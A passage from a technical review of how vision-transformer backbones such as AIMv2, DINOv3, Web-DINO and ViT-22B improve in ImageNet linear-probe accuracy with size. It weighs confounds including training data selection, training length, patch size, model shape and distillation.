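Probing only the last layer could understate the gain from size if larger models hold more of their useful information in earlier layers. Bolya and colleagues found that the best features for several tasks were in the middle of Perception Encoder, not at its output. The AIMv2 results show little sign that this affects the gain from size. Odonnat and colleagues probed eight positions in each layer they examined and picked the best one for every model and dataset. Average accuracy rose at both sizes, to 81.2% for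 AIMv2-L and 83.7% for AIMv2-3B, so the gain from size was 2.5 points, close to the 2.8 points at the output. They chose these positions by test accuracy, which inflates the scores somewhat at every size.

Other families offer only fragments:

- DFN-CLIP, a contrastive family trained on filtered web data, gains 0.4 points from ViT-L to ViT-H in Fini and colleagues' attentive probes, from 86.5% to 86.9%.
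- The original SigLIP gains 0.8 points in the same tests, from 86.5% for a ViT-L to 87.3% for a model with about 400 million parameters. The larger model also has smaller patches and a different shape, so the step is too mixed to give a rate.
- EVA-CLIP has scores at both ends of its range, but from different papers. *DINOv2* lists 86.4% for a ViT-g with about 1 billion parameters, and Siméoni and colleagues list 87.9% for the 18-billion-parameter model.

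The EVA-CLIP gain of 1.5 points over 4.2 doublings probably overstates the effect of model size. DINOv2's ViT-g scored 86.5% in the first paper and 87.3% in the second, so about half of the gain could come from the change of protocol and checkpoint. Subtracting that difference leaves 0.7 points, or less than 0.2 per doubling. This crude estimate falls between Google's last two steps, 0.26 and 0.10, and gives no evidence that training on captions prevents the slowdown seen with labels.

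### Why zero-shot accuracy is no substitute

Many image-text papers measure the effect of model size with zero-shot accuracy instead of linear probes. For each class, the text network turns a phrase such as "a photo of a beagle" into a vector, and the model picks the class whose vector is closest to the image's. This needs no labelled training images. Bolya and colleagues use zero-shot accuracy to show how their recipe scales across ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L. The gains from size are at least about as large as with the original CLIP recipe, and clearly larger on some hard test sets. The smaller Perception Encoder models that Meta released are unsuitable for comparing probe accuracy across sizes, because Meta distilled them from the largest one. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports improvements over SigLIP at every size in zero-shot classification, image-text retrieval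 and use inside vision-language models.

A zero-shot score depends on the text network as much as the backbone, and the two usually grow together. Between OpenCLIP's L/14 and H/14, the backbone doubled from 304 to 632 million parameters, while the text network nearly tripled, from about 124 to 354 million. Zero-shot errors fell by 11% and probe errors by 8%. The larger text network may explain some of the greater improvement in zero-shot accuracy.

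Within one family, zero-shot and linear-probe accuracy can still agree closely. From OpenCLIP's B/32 to H/14, zero-shot accuracy rises by 11.5 points and probe accuracy by 7.9, but the error rate falls by 34% in relative terms on both. Zero-shot scores are therefore adequate for showing the rough direction of OpenCLIP's trend.

Zero-shot accuracy and probe accuracy no longer agree when the models compared were trained by different methods. AIMv2 has no contrastive text network, so Fini and colleagues trained one afterwards on top of the frozen backbone. With it, AIMv2 reached 77.0% zero-shot accuracy, against 80.4% for SigLIP, but the ViT-L versions of the two models score almost the same in attentive probes, at 86.6% and 86.5%. A backbone such as ViT-22B or DINOv3 has no zero-shot score until someone trains a matching text network for it.

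### Image-text encoders in 2026

Developers of new training methods increasingly judge a backbone by how well a language model can use its features. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) introduces GenLIP, a generative method, and tests it mainly by freezing the backbone and fine-tuning an attached language model of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) drops the false pairs used in contrastive training. Its question-answering tests freeze both a ViT-B and the language model, and train only a small network between them. These scores depend on the language model as well as the backbone, so neither set of results extends the linear-probe curves.

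Researchers still use probes to adapt existing models to small datasets. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats a class's text vector as one more training example for a few-shot probe on frozen features. With modern backbones, the strength of the regularisation mattered more than its exact form. This is consistent with the ViT-22B results, whose developers suspect that the model's flat few-shot curves are partly due to too little regularisation. No new image-text family with ImageNet probes at several sizes above 1 billion parameters seems to have appeared in 2026, so AIMv2's step from 1.2 to 2.7 billion remains the best controlled evidence in that range.

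## Training data and training length as rival explanations

Meta raised the ImageNet probe accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter backbone by 2.4 points by changing only its training images. In the Web-DINO series, going from 1 to 7 billion parameters on a fixed set of images added only 1.3 points. Training for longer also raises accuracy, so if a larger model had better images or more training than a smaller one, those advantages may explain much of its lead.

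### Why size and data depend on each other

A small network has few parameters to store distinctions between images. Once those parameters are used up, training on more images doesn't improve it much. A large network can store finer distinctions, but it needs enough different images to learn them. If it is trained repeatedly on the same images, it can lower its training loss by memorising them, which doesn't help it with new images.

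The 2021 Google study shows that this effect can be strong. The table gives the study's ten-shot linear-probe accuracy, with training length held constant.

| Model | 30 million images | 3 billion images | Gain from more images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ti/16 (5.5 million parameters) | 51.6 | 52.1 | 0.5 |
| L/16 (303 million parameters) | 67.2 | 81.5 | 14.3 |
| Gain from size | 15.6 | 29.4 | |

The extra images added 0.5 points to one model and 14.3 to the other. The gains would have been about equal if size and data acted independently. Each doubling of parameters added 2.7 points with 30 million images and 5.1 with 3 billion, so the slope of a size trend depends on the dataset.

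Repetition caused some of the larger model's low accuracy with the small dataset. Each model processed 16.4 billion images, or about 550 passes through the set of 30 million. Zhai and colleagues report that L/16's error rate never fell below 27% on this set, which is an accuracy of 73%. The longest run ended at 67.2%, so the later passes seem to have lowered its accuracy by about 6 points.

Larger models can make use of more images. The largest models in the study improved when the dataset grew from 1 to 3 billion images, while the smaller Ti/16 and B/32 did not.

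Another experiment in the same study seems to contradict this. When Zhai and colleagues switched from JFT-300M, an older collection of 300 million images, to JFT-3B, accuracy rose by about 1 point for both B/32 and L/16. The improvement appeared before the models had completed a single pass through the older collection, so it can't have come only from avoiding repetition. The newer collection probably has better images or labels as well as more of them, and better data can help small models even when more data doesn't.

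### Training the same model for longer

Fan and colleagues trained their largest Web-DINO model on 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion images and report ImageNet probes for the three longest runs. Their collection has 2 billion images, so the two longest runs repeated images and tested the effect of longer training rather than more varied data. The segmentation column gives the overlap score on ADE20K with a linear decoder, and the last column gives depth-estimation error, where lower is better.

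| Images processed | Passes | ImageNet probe | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1 | 86.00 | 49.1 | 0.380 |
| 4 billion | 2 | 86.33 | 47.4 | 0.416 |
| 8 billion | 4 | 86.52 | 42.1 | 0.491 |

The first doubling of training length added 0.33 points and the second added 0.19. In the size series, accuracy rose by 0.42 points per doubling of parameters in the last step, from 5 to 7 billion, and by 0.30 per doubling over the full range from 3 to 7 billion. Doubling either the parameters or the images roughly doubles the training compute. At 7 billion parameters and 2 billion images, a developer with twice the compute would therefore have gained about as much from longer training as from a larger model.

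However, longer training made the features worse for segmentation and depth estimation. ImageNet accuracy rose by half a point, while segmentation fell by 7 points. Choosing each model's training length by ImageNet accuracy would favour long runs, which people using the features for other tasks might not want.

DINOv3 shows a similar benefit from longer training. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 87.2% after 200,000 steps and 88.2% after a million, a gain of 1.0 point from five times as many images, or about 0.4 points per doubling. Siméoni and colleagues also trained a smaller ViT-g for a million steps, and its ImageNet accuracy rose throughout too. Neither model had reached its limit, so comparing them after any fixed number of steps would measure both how fast they learn and how accurate they can become.

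### Changing which images a model learns from

DINOv3's training images came from a pool of about 17 billion public Instagram images. Siméoni and colleagues compared four ways of choosing from it:

- They drew 1.7 billion images at random.
- They sorted the pool into clusters of similar images, grouped those into larger clusters over five levels, and drew 1.7 billion images so that common subjects didn't crowd out rare ones.
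- They retrieved images similar to those in existing research datasets, which gave 139 million.
- They combined the balanced 1.7 billion with 28.5 million retrieved images and added some public datasets, including ImageNet itself.

A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on each dataset for 200,000 steps. The table covers ImageNet, the harder photographs of ObjectNet, and the plant and animal species of iNaturalist 2021.

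| Training images | Number | ImageNet | ObjectNet | iNaturalist 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 billion | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 |
| Balanced by clusters | 1.7 billion | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 |
| Retrieved | 139 million | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 |
| Final mixture | 1.7 billion | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 |

Replacing the random images with the final mixture raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.4 points and cut the error rate by 16%. Scaling Web-DINO from 1 to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 1.3 points and cut the error rate by 8%. The comparison is rough because the two papers use different image pools and probes, but each gain was measured within a single paper. Choosing better images raised ImageNet accuracy more than making the model nearly six times as large.

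The content of the images mattered much more than their number. The model trained on the retrieved set scored 1.9 points higher on ImageNet than the one trained on the random set, even though the retrieved set had a twelfth as many images. At the full run's batch size of 4,096, a model would process about 820 million images in 200,000 steps, which is less than half a pass through the random set and about six passes through the retrieved one.

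*DINOv2* had earlier found almost the same effect in a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The researchers trained it for the same number of steps on either 142 million random web images or 142 million selected ones. Accuracy was 83.3% with the random images and 85.8% with the selected ones, a difference of 2.5 points. The final ViT-g scored 2.0 points higher than a ViT-L that the team also trained from scratch. Selection helped the 1.1-billion-parameter model about as much as it later helped the 7-billion-parameter one, so extra size doesn't seem to make up for unselected images within this range.

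How well a selection of training images works depends on the test. Fan and colleagues kept only the 1.3% of their images that showed charts, tables or documents, and trained a 2-billion-parameter model on them until it had seen 2 billion images, counting repeats, or about 77 passes through the selection. The model averaged 53.7% on the question-answering tests, compared with 50.8% for the same model trained on the full collection and 53.9% for one with 7 billion parameters. Selection nearly matched a threefold increase in size, but almost all of the gain came from questions about charts and text. Accuracy on general questions fell by 2 points.

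### When a larger model has too little to learn

Fan and colleagues ran the reverse test, making the model larger while keeping the dataset small. When they pretrained Web-DINO models on ImageNet-1k alone, neither linear-probe accuracy nor question-answering accuracy clearly improved with size. Average question-answering accuracy was 46.4% at 1 billion parameters, 46.0% at 2 billion, 46.4% at 3 billion and 46.3% at 5 billion. For models of the same four sizes pretrained on web images, it rose steadily from 49.0% to 52.8%.

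A model with 1.1 billion parameters has nearly 900 parameters per image when trained on ImageNet, but only about half a parameter per image when trained on 2 billion web images. On ImageNet, it can probably already learn whatever this method can extract from so few images, in which case adding parameters would not help.

The test changed training length as well as variety, though. Three hundred passes through ImageNet amount to about 384 million images, roughly a fifth of what the web-trained models processed. Short training could explain some of the flat trend, although training longer on the same 1.28 million images might well have made the results worse.

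Larger models can still do better when trained on ImageNet alone, as MAE did when it gained almost 9 points between ViT-B and ViT-H. Those models have 86 to 632 million parameters, so they may still have been too small for the size of the dataset to limit them. MAE also hides a different random set of patches each time it sees an image, which makes repetition less of a problem. The point at which a dataset becomes too small therefore depends on the training method as well as the model.

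A large and varied dataset also doesn't guarantee that larger models will do better. Fan and colleagues trained CLIP models on the same 2 billion images with their captions. Average question-answering accuracy rose from 52.3% at 1 billion parameters to 53.2% at 3 billion, but was 53.0% at 7 billion. Web-DINO, trained on the images alone, kept improving over this range and overtook CLIP at 5 billion. The researchers conclude that image-only training scales better, but they tested only one CLIP training recipe, and other image-text model families have improved with size in this range.

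### Test-related images in pretraining

Several of the best backbones were trained on ImageNet, or on images chosen to resemble it, before being probed on it. For DINOv3, 10% of training batches contained only ImageNet-1k images. Over a million steps that is about 410 million images, or 320 passes if the batches used the 1.28 million training images. DINOv2's dataset included the 14 million images of ImageNet-22k, a larger collection from the same project, and *DINOv2* describes retrieving another 32 similar web images for each training image in ImageNet-1k. The categories in Google's JFT cover many of the same things as ImageNet's, and both datasets consist largely of web images.

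Copies of test images in the training data are the most serious concern, because a model could classify them from memory instead of by what they show. Zhai and colleagues removed near-duplicates that made up only 0.03% of JFT-3B. *DINOv2* describes a much broader filter, which scored each web image's similarity to the images in the evaluation datasets and discarded whole groups of near-duplicates if any member was too similar. This reduced the pool from 1.1 billion images to 744 million. Siméoni and colleagues don't mention a comparable step in their main description of the DINOv3 dataset.

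Even undetected copies probably could not raise a score much. Suppose 5% of the validation images had copies in the pretraining set, and each copy guaranteed a correct answer. A model with an error rate of 12% would already get most of those images right, so its accuracy would rise by only 5% × 12% = 0.6 points. That is still more than Google's series gained between ViT-G and ViT-22B. Copies could also distort the trend across model sizes if larger models memorised more of them.

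The objection to pretraining a backbone on images that merely resemble ImageNet is that the linear-probe score then measures preparation for one test, while readers take it as a measure of general visual ability. Pretraining on the ImageNet training images themselves is not cheating, because the probe trains on them anyway, with labels.

DINOv3's comparison of datasets supports this objection. Retrieving images similar to research datasets added 1.9 points on ImageNet but only 0.4 on ObjectNet, while balancing the subjects added 0.6 points on ImageNet and 2.0 on ObjectNet. If ObjectNet better measures accuracy on unfamiliar photographs, most of the ImageNet gain from retrieval came from training images that more closely matched the test images.

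*DINOv2* provides the best test of whether this advantage depends on pretraining on the tested classes. A ViT-g pretrained on ImageNet-22k scored 85.9% on the ImageNet-1k probe. One pretrained on the same dataset without the ImageNet-1k classes scored 85.3%, still 2.0 points above the model trained on random web images. Most of the advantage over random web images therefore doesn't depend on pretraining on the tested classes. Removing them caused a larger drop on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier models got wrong, where accuracy fell from 73.5% to 70.3%. The remaining 13 million or so images still came from the ImageNet project, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit from ImageNet's general style.

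DINOv2 also reports gains on datasets that weren't used to select its training images. Compared with random images, the selected images raised accuracy from 68.0% to 82.3% on iNaturalist 2018, a test of species recognition, but only from 67.2% to 67.6% on Places205, a test of scene recognition. ImageNet-22k has many animals and plants, so iNaturalist is close to the selected material. These results fit the view that selection helps most with subjects that the chosen datasets already cover.

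Overlap between training images and ImageNet is a bigger problem when comparing model families than when comparing sizes within a family. All the models in a size series learn from the same images, so any accuracy gained from ImageNet-like data largely cancels out. It doesn't cancel between DINOv3 and Web-DINO, which learned from different images. Fan and colleagues warn that DINOv2's training data was closer to the standard vision tests than Web-DINO's, and DINOv3 went further by including ImageNet-1k in a large share of its batches.

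### What should stay equal across sizes

The usual way to build a fair series is to give every model the same number of images, as in Web-DINO and AIMv2. This is simple, but larger models then use more compute. A common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

For each token, training uses about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process the image and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. A model ten times larger therefore uses about ten times the compute when trained on the same number of images.

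The compute needed to train on the same number of images also differs between methods. A label-trained ViT with 14-pixel patches processes 256 patches per image. DINOv3's student processes 904, from two large crops of 256 patches each and eight small crops of 49 each, and the teacher adds more compute.

The models can also be compared at equal compute. The 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO model used as much compute on 2 billion images as the 1-billion-parameter model would use on about 11 billion. Nobody has published that longer run. If the smaller model gained 0.3 points per doubling of images, as the larger one did at first, it would gain about 0.8 points and close more than half of the 1.3-point gap. This is a guess, because the smaller model might run out of capacity sooner.

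When training length varies within a series, gains per unit of compute can follow a different pattern from the gains alone. From ViT-G upwards, Google trained each larger model on fewer images. The table is based on the assumption that the ViT-g in the probe results is the 2021 study's model, which processed 16.4 billion images.

| Step | Doublings of parameters | Errors removed per doubling | Doublings of compute | Errors removed per doubling |
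|---|---|---|---|---|
| g to G | 0.87 | 4.7% | 1.19 | 3.5% |
| G to e | 1.09 | 2.3% | 0.77 | 3.3% |
| e to 22B | 2.47 | 0.9% | 1.97 | 1.2% |

The return per doubling of parameters halves from the first step to the second, but the return per doubling of compute barely changes, so the apparent slowdown at ViT-e came mostly from its shorter training. The drop at ViT-22B remains when measured by compute. There is also an earlier drop after the step from L to g, which removed about 7% of errors per doubling of compute, though that step also changed the patch size. Training length therefore explains some of the flattening in Google's series, but not most of it.

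A third approach is to look for the best split between model size and data at each compute budget. Researchers train models of several sizes for as long as the budget allows and note which size does best. They repeat this with larger budgets to see how the best size and the best number of images grow.

*Abra* (2026) studies models that learn to generate images by removing noise, and measures ImageNet linear-probe accuracy at each model's best layer and noise level. As the compute budget grew, the best ratio of tokens to parameters for the probe rose steadily, so more of the extra compute should go to data than to model size. Google's largest models were instead trained on fewer and fewer images per parameter. If the finding carried over to label-trained models, ViT-22B would be much too large for its training run. But Zhai and colleagues, who studied label-trained models, had recommended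 nearly the opposite, favoring larger models and fewer steps when data is plentiful.

The best split also depends on the training method. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) estimates it for CLIP and for MaMMUT, which learns to write captions as well as match them to images. For the same budget, MaMMUT's best split used fewer image-text pairs than CLIP's. These estimates are based on zero-shot ImageNet accuracy, so the exact numbers may not hold for linear probes.

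Formulas for the best split come mostly from language models, which typically train on each piece of text once. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026), a study of models that read heart recordings, points out that the number of unique samples and the number processed are then the same. Vision models often repeat their data, so they process more images than they have unique ones. Web-DINO's longest run processed 8 billion images but had only 2 billion unique ones, and DINOv3 trained on some images hundreds of times and others only once or twice. Using the number processed in such a formula counts repeated images as new ones.

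The best split between model size and training length helps developers decide how to spend a training budget. Someone who will run the finished model on billions of images may prefer a smaller one trained for longer than the formula's optimum. To find out how much accuracy size alone can add, researchers would have to train models of every size on ample data until they stopped improving. Zhai and colleagues came close to this for models of up to 2 billion parameters by plotting the best result at each size. Doing the same for larger models would mean extending runs that already take thousands of chip-days each.

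## Model shape, patch size and distillation

Google's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 differ mainly in patch size. They have 87 and 86 million parameters, but their linear probes score 80.18% and 84.20% on ImageNet. That 4-point difference is larger than the 2.5 points between ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, which has 3.5 times as many parameters. Published "small" and "large" models often also differ in patch size, proportions, or whether they were distilled from a larger model. Any of these differences can affect the trend across model sizes as much as parameter count does.

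### Patch size and token count

A 224-pixel image gives 49 tokens with 32-pixel patches and 196 with 16-pixel patches, so ViT-B/16 does about four times as much arithmetic as ViT-B/32. But ViT-B/32 has slightly more parameters, because its patch map takes in 3,072 colour values per patch instead of 768.

Large patches probably reduce accuracy in two ways. ViT-B encodes each patch as 768 numbers before the first layer, enough for all the values in a 16-pixel patch but only a quarter of those in a 32-pixel patch. Larger patches also produce fewer tokens, so the attention layers have fewer image regions to compare.

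*FOVI* (2026), which studies image sampling modelled on the human eye, partly separates these two effects. With about 50,000 pixels per image, a 29-million-parameter DINOv3 model reached a classification accuracy of 79.4% with 196 patches and 73.4% with 64. With 64 patches and 4,096 pixels, it reached 69.3%. Accuracy therefore depends on both the number of patches and the detail inside each patch.

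In some cases, adding tokens improves accuracy with less computation than adding parameters. *CanViT* (2026) reports linear probes for segmentation on ADE20K at several image sizes. DINOv3's ViT-S scored 40.9 with 576 tokens, while ViT-B scored 40.6 with 256. ViT-S has a quarter of ViT-B's parameters and needed a third less arithmetic per image, even with the extra tokens.

Patch size also affects Google's main series, where the step from L/16 to g/14 raises the token count from 196 to 256. Between the two B models, two doublings of the token count removed 20% of the errors, or about 11% per doubling. The step from 196 to 256 tokens is 0.39 of a doubling, so at that rate it would remove about 4% of ViT-L's errors, or 0.6 of the 1.85 points gained. The remaining gain is about 0.7 points per doubling of parameters, compared with 1.06 without this adjustment.

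With this correction, the slowdown starts below 1 billion parameters. Each doubling of parameters removes 8.9% of the errors from B to L. From L to g, the uncorrected figure is 8.2%, which looks like a steady rate, but the correction lowers it to about 6%. The correction may be too large, since going from 16 to 14 pixels probably helps less, per doubling of tokens, than going from 32 to 16. But the difference between the B/32 and B/16 scores is unlikely to be due to chance, because OpenAI's CLIP gained 4.2 points from the same change in patch size and OpenCLIP gained 3.8.

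### Width, depth and the shape of SoViT-400M

Width is how many numbers describe each token, and depth is how many rounds of attention and processing the tokens go through. The parameter count grows with depth × width², so a wide, shallow model can be the same size as a narrow, deep one.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues searched for the best shape for a given amount of training compute. They varied width, depth and the hidden width of the feed-forward part one at a time, and fitted this formula to the ten-shot ImageNet error:

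error ≈ α x^(−a) + (β x^b + ξ) t^(−c) + ε

Here x is the dimension being varied, t is training compute, ε is the error floor and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term is the error from a dimension that is too small, so it falls as x grows. The second is the error from too little training. It rises with x, because a larger model gets through fewer images on the same budget. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the best value:

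best x ∝ t^s, where s = c / (a + b)

The fitted exponents were about 0.22 for width, 0.45 for depth and 0.6 for hidden width. If only one dimension is adjusted, the best width therefore grows 1.7-fold with ten times the compute, the best depth 2.8-fold and the best hidden width 4-fold. When all three were scaled together, the best parameter count grew only about 2.5-fold for each tenfold increase in compute.

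They used the rule to design SoViT-400M, with the same training compute as ViT-g.

| Model | Parameters, millions | Width | Depth | Hidden width | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L/16 | 303 | 1,024 | 24 | 4,096 | 86.7 |
| SoViT-400M/14 | 428 | 1,152 | 27 | 4,304 | 88.2 |
| g/14 | 1,011 | 1,408 | 40 | 6,144 | 88.4 |

SoViT-400M scores 1.5 points higher than ViT-L and ViT-g scores 1.7 points higher, but SoViT-400M adds less than a fifth as many parameters. Its shape can't be credited with all of this, because it also has smaller patches than ViT-L and processed 40 billion images, compared with 16 billion for ViT-g. The extra images brought its training compute up to that of the larger ViT-g. The comparison therefore supports the claim that, with the compute used for ViT-g, Google could have trained a model less than half the size to nearly the same probe accuracy.

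A smaller experiment isolates the effect of shape better. At equal compute, a shape-optimised model with about 150 million parameters reached 78.5% in the ten-shot test, against 76.6% for ViT-B/14. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also trained a model the same size as the optimised one but with ViT-B's proportions. Its accuracy fell between those of the other two, so size and shape each contributed to the improvement.

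The best shape for classification may not suit other tasks. On panoptic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a category and separates individual objects, SoViT-400M scored 43.7, much closer to ViT-L's 43.5 than to ViT-g's 44.8. ViT-g also led SoViT-400M by 2 points on GQA, a benchmark of questions about images.

### Shape changes inside the published series

The first step in Fan and colleagues' Web-DINO series, from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters, changes the model's shape as well as its size. The larger model has 1.75 times the width but 40% fewer layers, and its probe has 1.75 times as many features. If depth matters as much for self-supervised models as the SoViT exponents imply for label-trained ones, a 2-billion-parameter model with the original proportions would have gained more than the observed 0.46 points.

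The last Web-DINO step isolates the effect of width better, since both models have 32 layers and differ only in width and the corresponding hidden width. Accuracy rose by 0.16 points, too little to support a rule about width.

ViT-22B departs even further from the SoViT pattern. Compared with ViT-e, it has 3.4 times the width, 1.6 times the hidden width and 8 fewer layers. Under the fitted exponents, hidden width should grow fastest and width slowest. A poor shape is therefore another possible reason, besides short training, why ViT-22B gained only 0.25 points from 5.5 times as many parameters.

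Applying the SoViT exponents to ViT-22B is speculative because it extrapolates almost fourteenfold from the largest model in the SoViT sweeps, which had about 1.6 billion parameters by the parameter formula. Djolonga and colleagues don't report a 22-billion-parameter model of any other shape, and training one to test the extrapolation would be expensive.

### How DINOv3's smaller models learned from the largest

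Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. These outputs contain more information than a label does. For example, if the teacher gives a photograph a high probability of "husky" and a smaller one of "malamute", its output also indicates that the two breeds look alike.

Siméoni and colleagues distilled DINOv3's 7-billion-parameter model into five vision transformers with 21 to 840 million parameters. They kept the training objective of the large model's first phase but replaced the slowly updated teacher with the finished large model, whose weights stayed fixed. The students trained for a million steps, then for 250,000 more with a falling learning rate, and finally on larger images.

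Distillation takes a lot of compute mainly because of the teacher, which uses 3,550 billion operations to process one 256-pixel image, compared with 163 billion for ViT-L. The researchers therefore trained several students at once and shared the teacher's outputs among them, so each additional student added only the compute for its own training.

For most of the family, Siméoni and colleagues report accuracy on ImageNet-ReaL, a relabelled version of the validation set that accepts more than one correct answer per image. *CanViT* provides the missing ordinary ImageNet scores, from probes of all five students at 512 pixels. The teacher's scores and the ViT-H+ score of 87.9% used to calculate the last rate come from Siméoni and colleagues.

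| Model | Parameters, millions | ImageNet | ImageNet-ReaL | ImageNet points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 22 | 81.40 | 87.0 | – |
| S+ | 29 | 82.89 | 88.0 | 3.6 |
| B | 86 | 85.00 | 89.3 | 1.3 |
| L | 303 | 87.44 | 90.2 | 1.3 |
| H+ | 840 | 87.65 | 90.3 | 0.1 |
| 7B (teacher) | 6,716 | 88.4 | 90.3 | 0.2 |

*CanViT* used probe settings chosen for ImageNet-ReaL, which may explain why it reports 87.65% for ViT-H+ instead of 87.9%. This difference is larger than the gain from L to H+, so the exact rate for that step means little.

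The rate from S to S+ stands out. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) builds models that closely match the DINOv3 sizes, and its S+ differs from its S only in its larger feed-forward part. If the original DINOv3 models also differ only in this way, a third more parameters in the feed-forward part added 1.5 points. That would fit the SoViT finding that hidden width should grow fastest.

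### Why the gap to the teacher understates the return to size

Between ViT-L and its teacher, accuracy rises by only about 1 point while the parameter count grows 22-fold. A reader could take this as proof that size adds almost nothing above 300 million parameters. But the small model's score already includes some of the benefit of having trained the large one. The return to training a larger model directly has two parts:

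teacher − L trained alone = (teacher − distilled L) + (distilled L − L trained alone)

The DINOv3 table gives only the first part on the right. Measuring the second part, the gain from distillation, would take a ViT-L trained on the same data without the teacher, which Siméoni and colleagues don't report.

DINOv2 suggests that comparing a large model with its distilled students can greatly understate the return to size. Its 1.1-billion-parameter ViT-g scored 2.0 points higher than a ViT-L trained from scratch, while Siméoni and colleagues say that its smaller students could perform on par with their teacher. Distillation nearly closed the gap by improving the students, so the small gap doesn't mean that the large model gained nothing from its size. If distillation also added 2 points to DINOv3's ViT-L, the direct return to size would be about 3 points instead of 1.

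The same problem affects the shape of the curve. From B to L, the DINOv3 students gain 1.3 points per doubling, almost the same as Google's label-trained models. Beyond L, the gains nearly stop, within a point of the teacher's score. Students trained to copy a teacher will tend to level off near its accuracy, even if larger models could do better when trained without one. This plateau is therefore weak evidence that vision transformers in general have stopped improving with size.

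### Whether a good small model needs a large teacher

Siméoni and colleagues argue that very large models are worth training because they can be distilled into smaller ones "with little or no loss of quality". Their ViT-H+ supports this, scoring 0.5 points below a teacher eight times its size on ImageNet. Djolonga and colleagues offer similar evidence from ViT-22B, which they distilled into a ViT-B that reached 88.6% on ImageNet. They call this the best result for a model of that size at the time. But they don't describe it as a linear-probe score, so it can't be compared directly with their own ViT-B/16's linear-probe score of 84.2%.

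On this view, a 7-billion-parameter backbone should be judged by how much it improves the models that people will run. Training the DINOv3 teacher took 61,440 GPU-hours, and the training compute counted for the ViT-L distilled from it should include a share of that.

Other results suggest that the teacher need not be so large. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) distilled a ViT-S from DINOv2's ViT-B, using only ImageNet images. This student beat the official DINOv2 ViT-S, whose teacher was the much larger ViT-g, on the ImageNet linear probe. The result shows that a larger teacher doesn't guarantee a better student, but it doesn't prove that the smaller teacher was as good, because the test favours a student trained only on ImageNet images. The long training of DINOv3's students may also account for some of their accuracy, as it probably did for SoViT-400M.

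Distillation can also lose a lot of accuracy when the student processes images differently from the teacher. CanViT-B learned to predict the features of DINOv3's ViT-B from a series of 128-pixel glimpses of each image. With its weights frozen, it reached 81.1% on ImageNet, compared with 85.0% for its teacher. That teacher was itself distilled from the 7-billion-parameter model, so CanViT-B is also two distillations away from the model that learned directly from images.

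### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so each layer combines nearby pixels, and the network combines distant ones only after many layers. Siméoni and colleagues distilled the DINOv3 teacher into four networks that use ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design. The table compares the two largest with the vision transformers that have the same size letter and were distilled from the same teacher. Arithmetic is in billions of operations for a 512-pixel image, and the ADE20K column gives the overlap score for segmentation.

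| Model | Parameters, millions | Arithmetic | ImageNet-ReaL | ObjectNet | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 81 | 89.2 | 61.3 | 46.3 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 216 | 89.3 | 64.1 | 51.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 152 | 89.4 | 65.2 | 47.8 |
| ViT-L | 300 | 721 | 90.2 | 74.8 | 54.9 |

At about 90 million parameters, the vision transformer and the ConvNeXt score about the same on ImageNet-ReaL, but the ConvNeXt needs well under half the arithmetic. The transformer is clearly better on ObjectNet and segmentation. Parameter count alone would predict none of these differences. The results don't show how well a ConvNeXt would learn without a transformer teacher, because a transformer supplied its training targets.

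Which training method scores higher can depend on image size. At 256 pixels, ConvNeXt-L trained on ImageNet-22k labels scored 89.6% on ImageNet-ReaL, and the distilled version scored 88.9%. At 512 pixels, the label-trained network fell to 88.1% while the distilled one rose to 89.4%.

There is less evidence about very large convolutional networks. Djolonga and colleagues report a probe accuracy of 85.5% on 360-pixel images for ALIGN, an image-text model with a convolutional backbone. That is between the scores of ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, which used smaller images. Siméoni and colleagues tested how well models work across regions and income levels. SEERv2, a self-supervised convolutional network with 10 billion parameters, scored 59.7% on the low-income group, against 67.4% for DINOv2's ViT-g, which has about a ninth as many parameters. SEERv2 learned from different images, so its architecture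 may not explain the gap, but its larger size did not close it.

The available comparisons for several other large designs use fine-tuning. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues list SwinV2-G, a 3-billion-parameter transformer that limits attention to local windows, at 90.2% on ImageNet. CoAtNet-6, which mixes convolution with attention and has 1.5 billion parameters, reached 90.4%. Both scores are close to those of the fine-tuned ViT-g and ViT-G, but fine-tuning narrows differences between backbones, so they can't be placed on a linear-probe curve.

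*Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) also compares fine-tuned models. At 224 pixels, DINOv3's ConvNeXt-B beat its ViT-B on six of seven X-ray datasets, mostly by less than a point, and lost by 2.2 points on the other. So a convolutional network can be the better choice for a specialised task, though this comparison doesn't measure how useful its frozen features are.

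### Sparse models and two ways to count parameters

A sparse mixture-of-experts transformer replaces the feed-forward part of some layers with many parallel copies, called experts, each with its own weights. A small router sends each token to one or two experts, so the parameter count can grow many times over while the computation per token barely changes. According to Djolonga and colleagues, the largest sparse vision model reported by early 2023 had 15 billion parameters.

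The size of a mixture-of-experts model can be measured by its total parameters or by the parameters each token uses, and the two can differ widely. Suppose that half of ViT-B's 12 layers had 32 experts each, with two active per token. Each expert has 4.72 million parameters, so the 31 extra experts in each of the six layers would add 878 million in all. The model would have about 964 million parameters, nearly as many as ViT-g, but each token would use only about 114 million, compared with about 86 million in an ordinary ViT-B.

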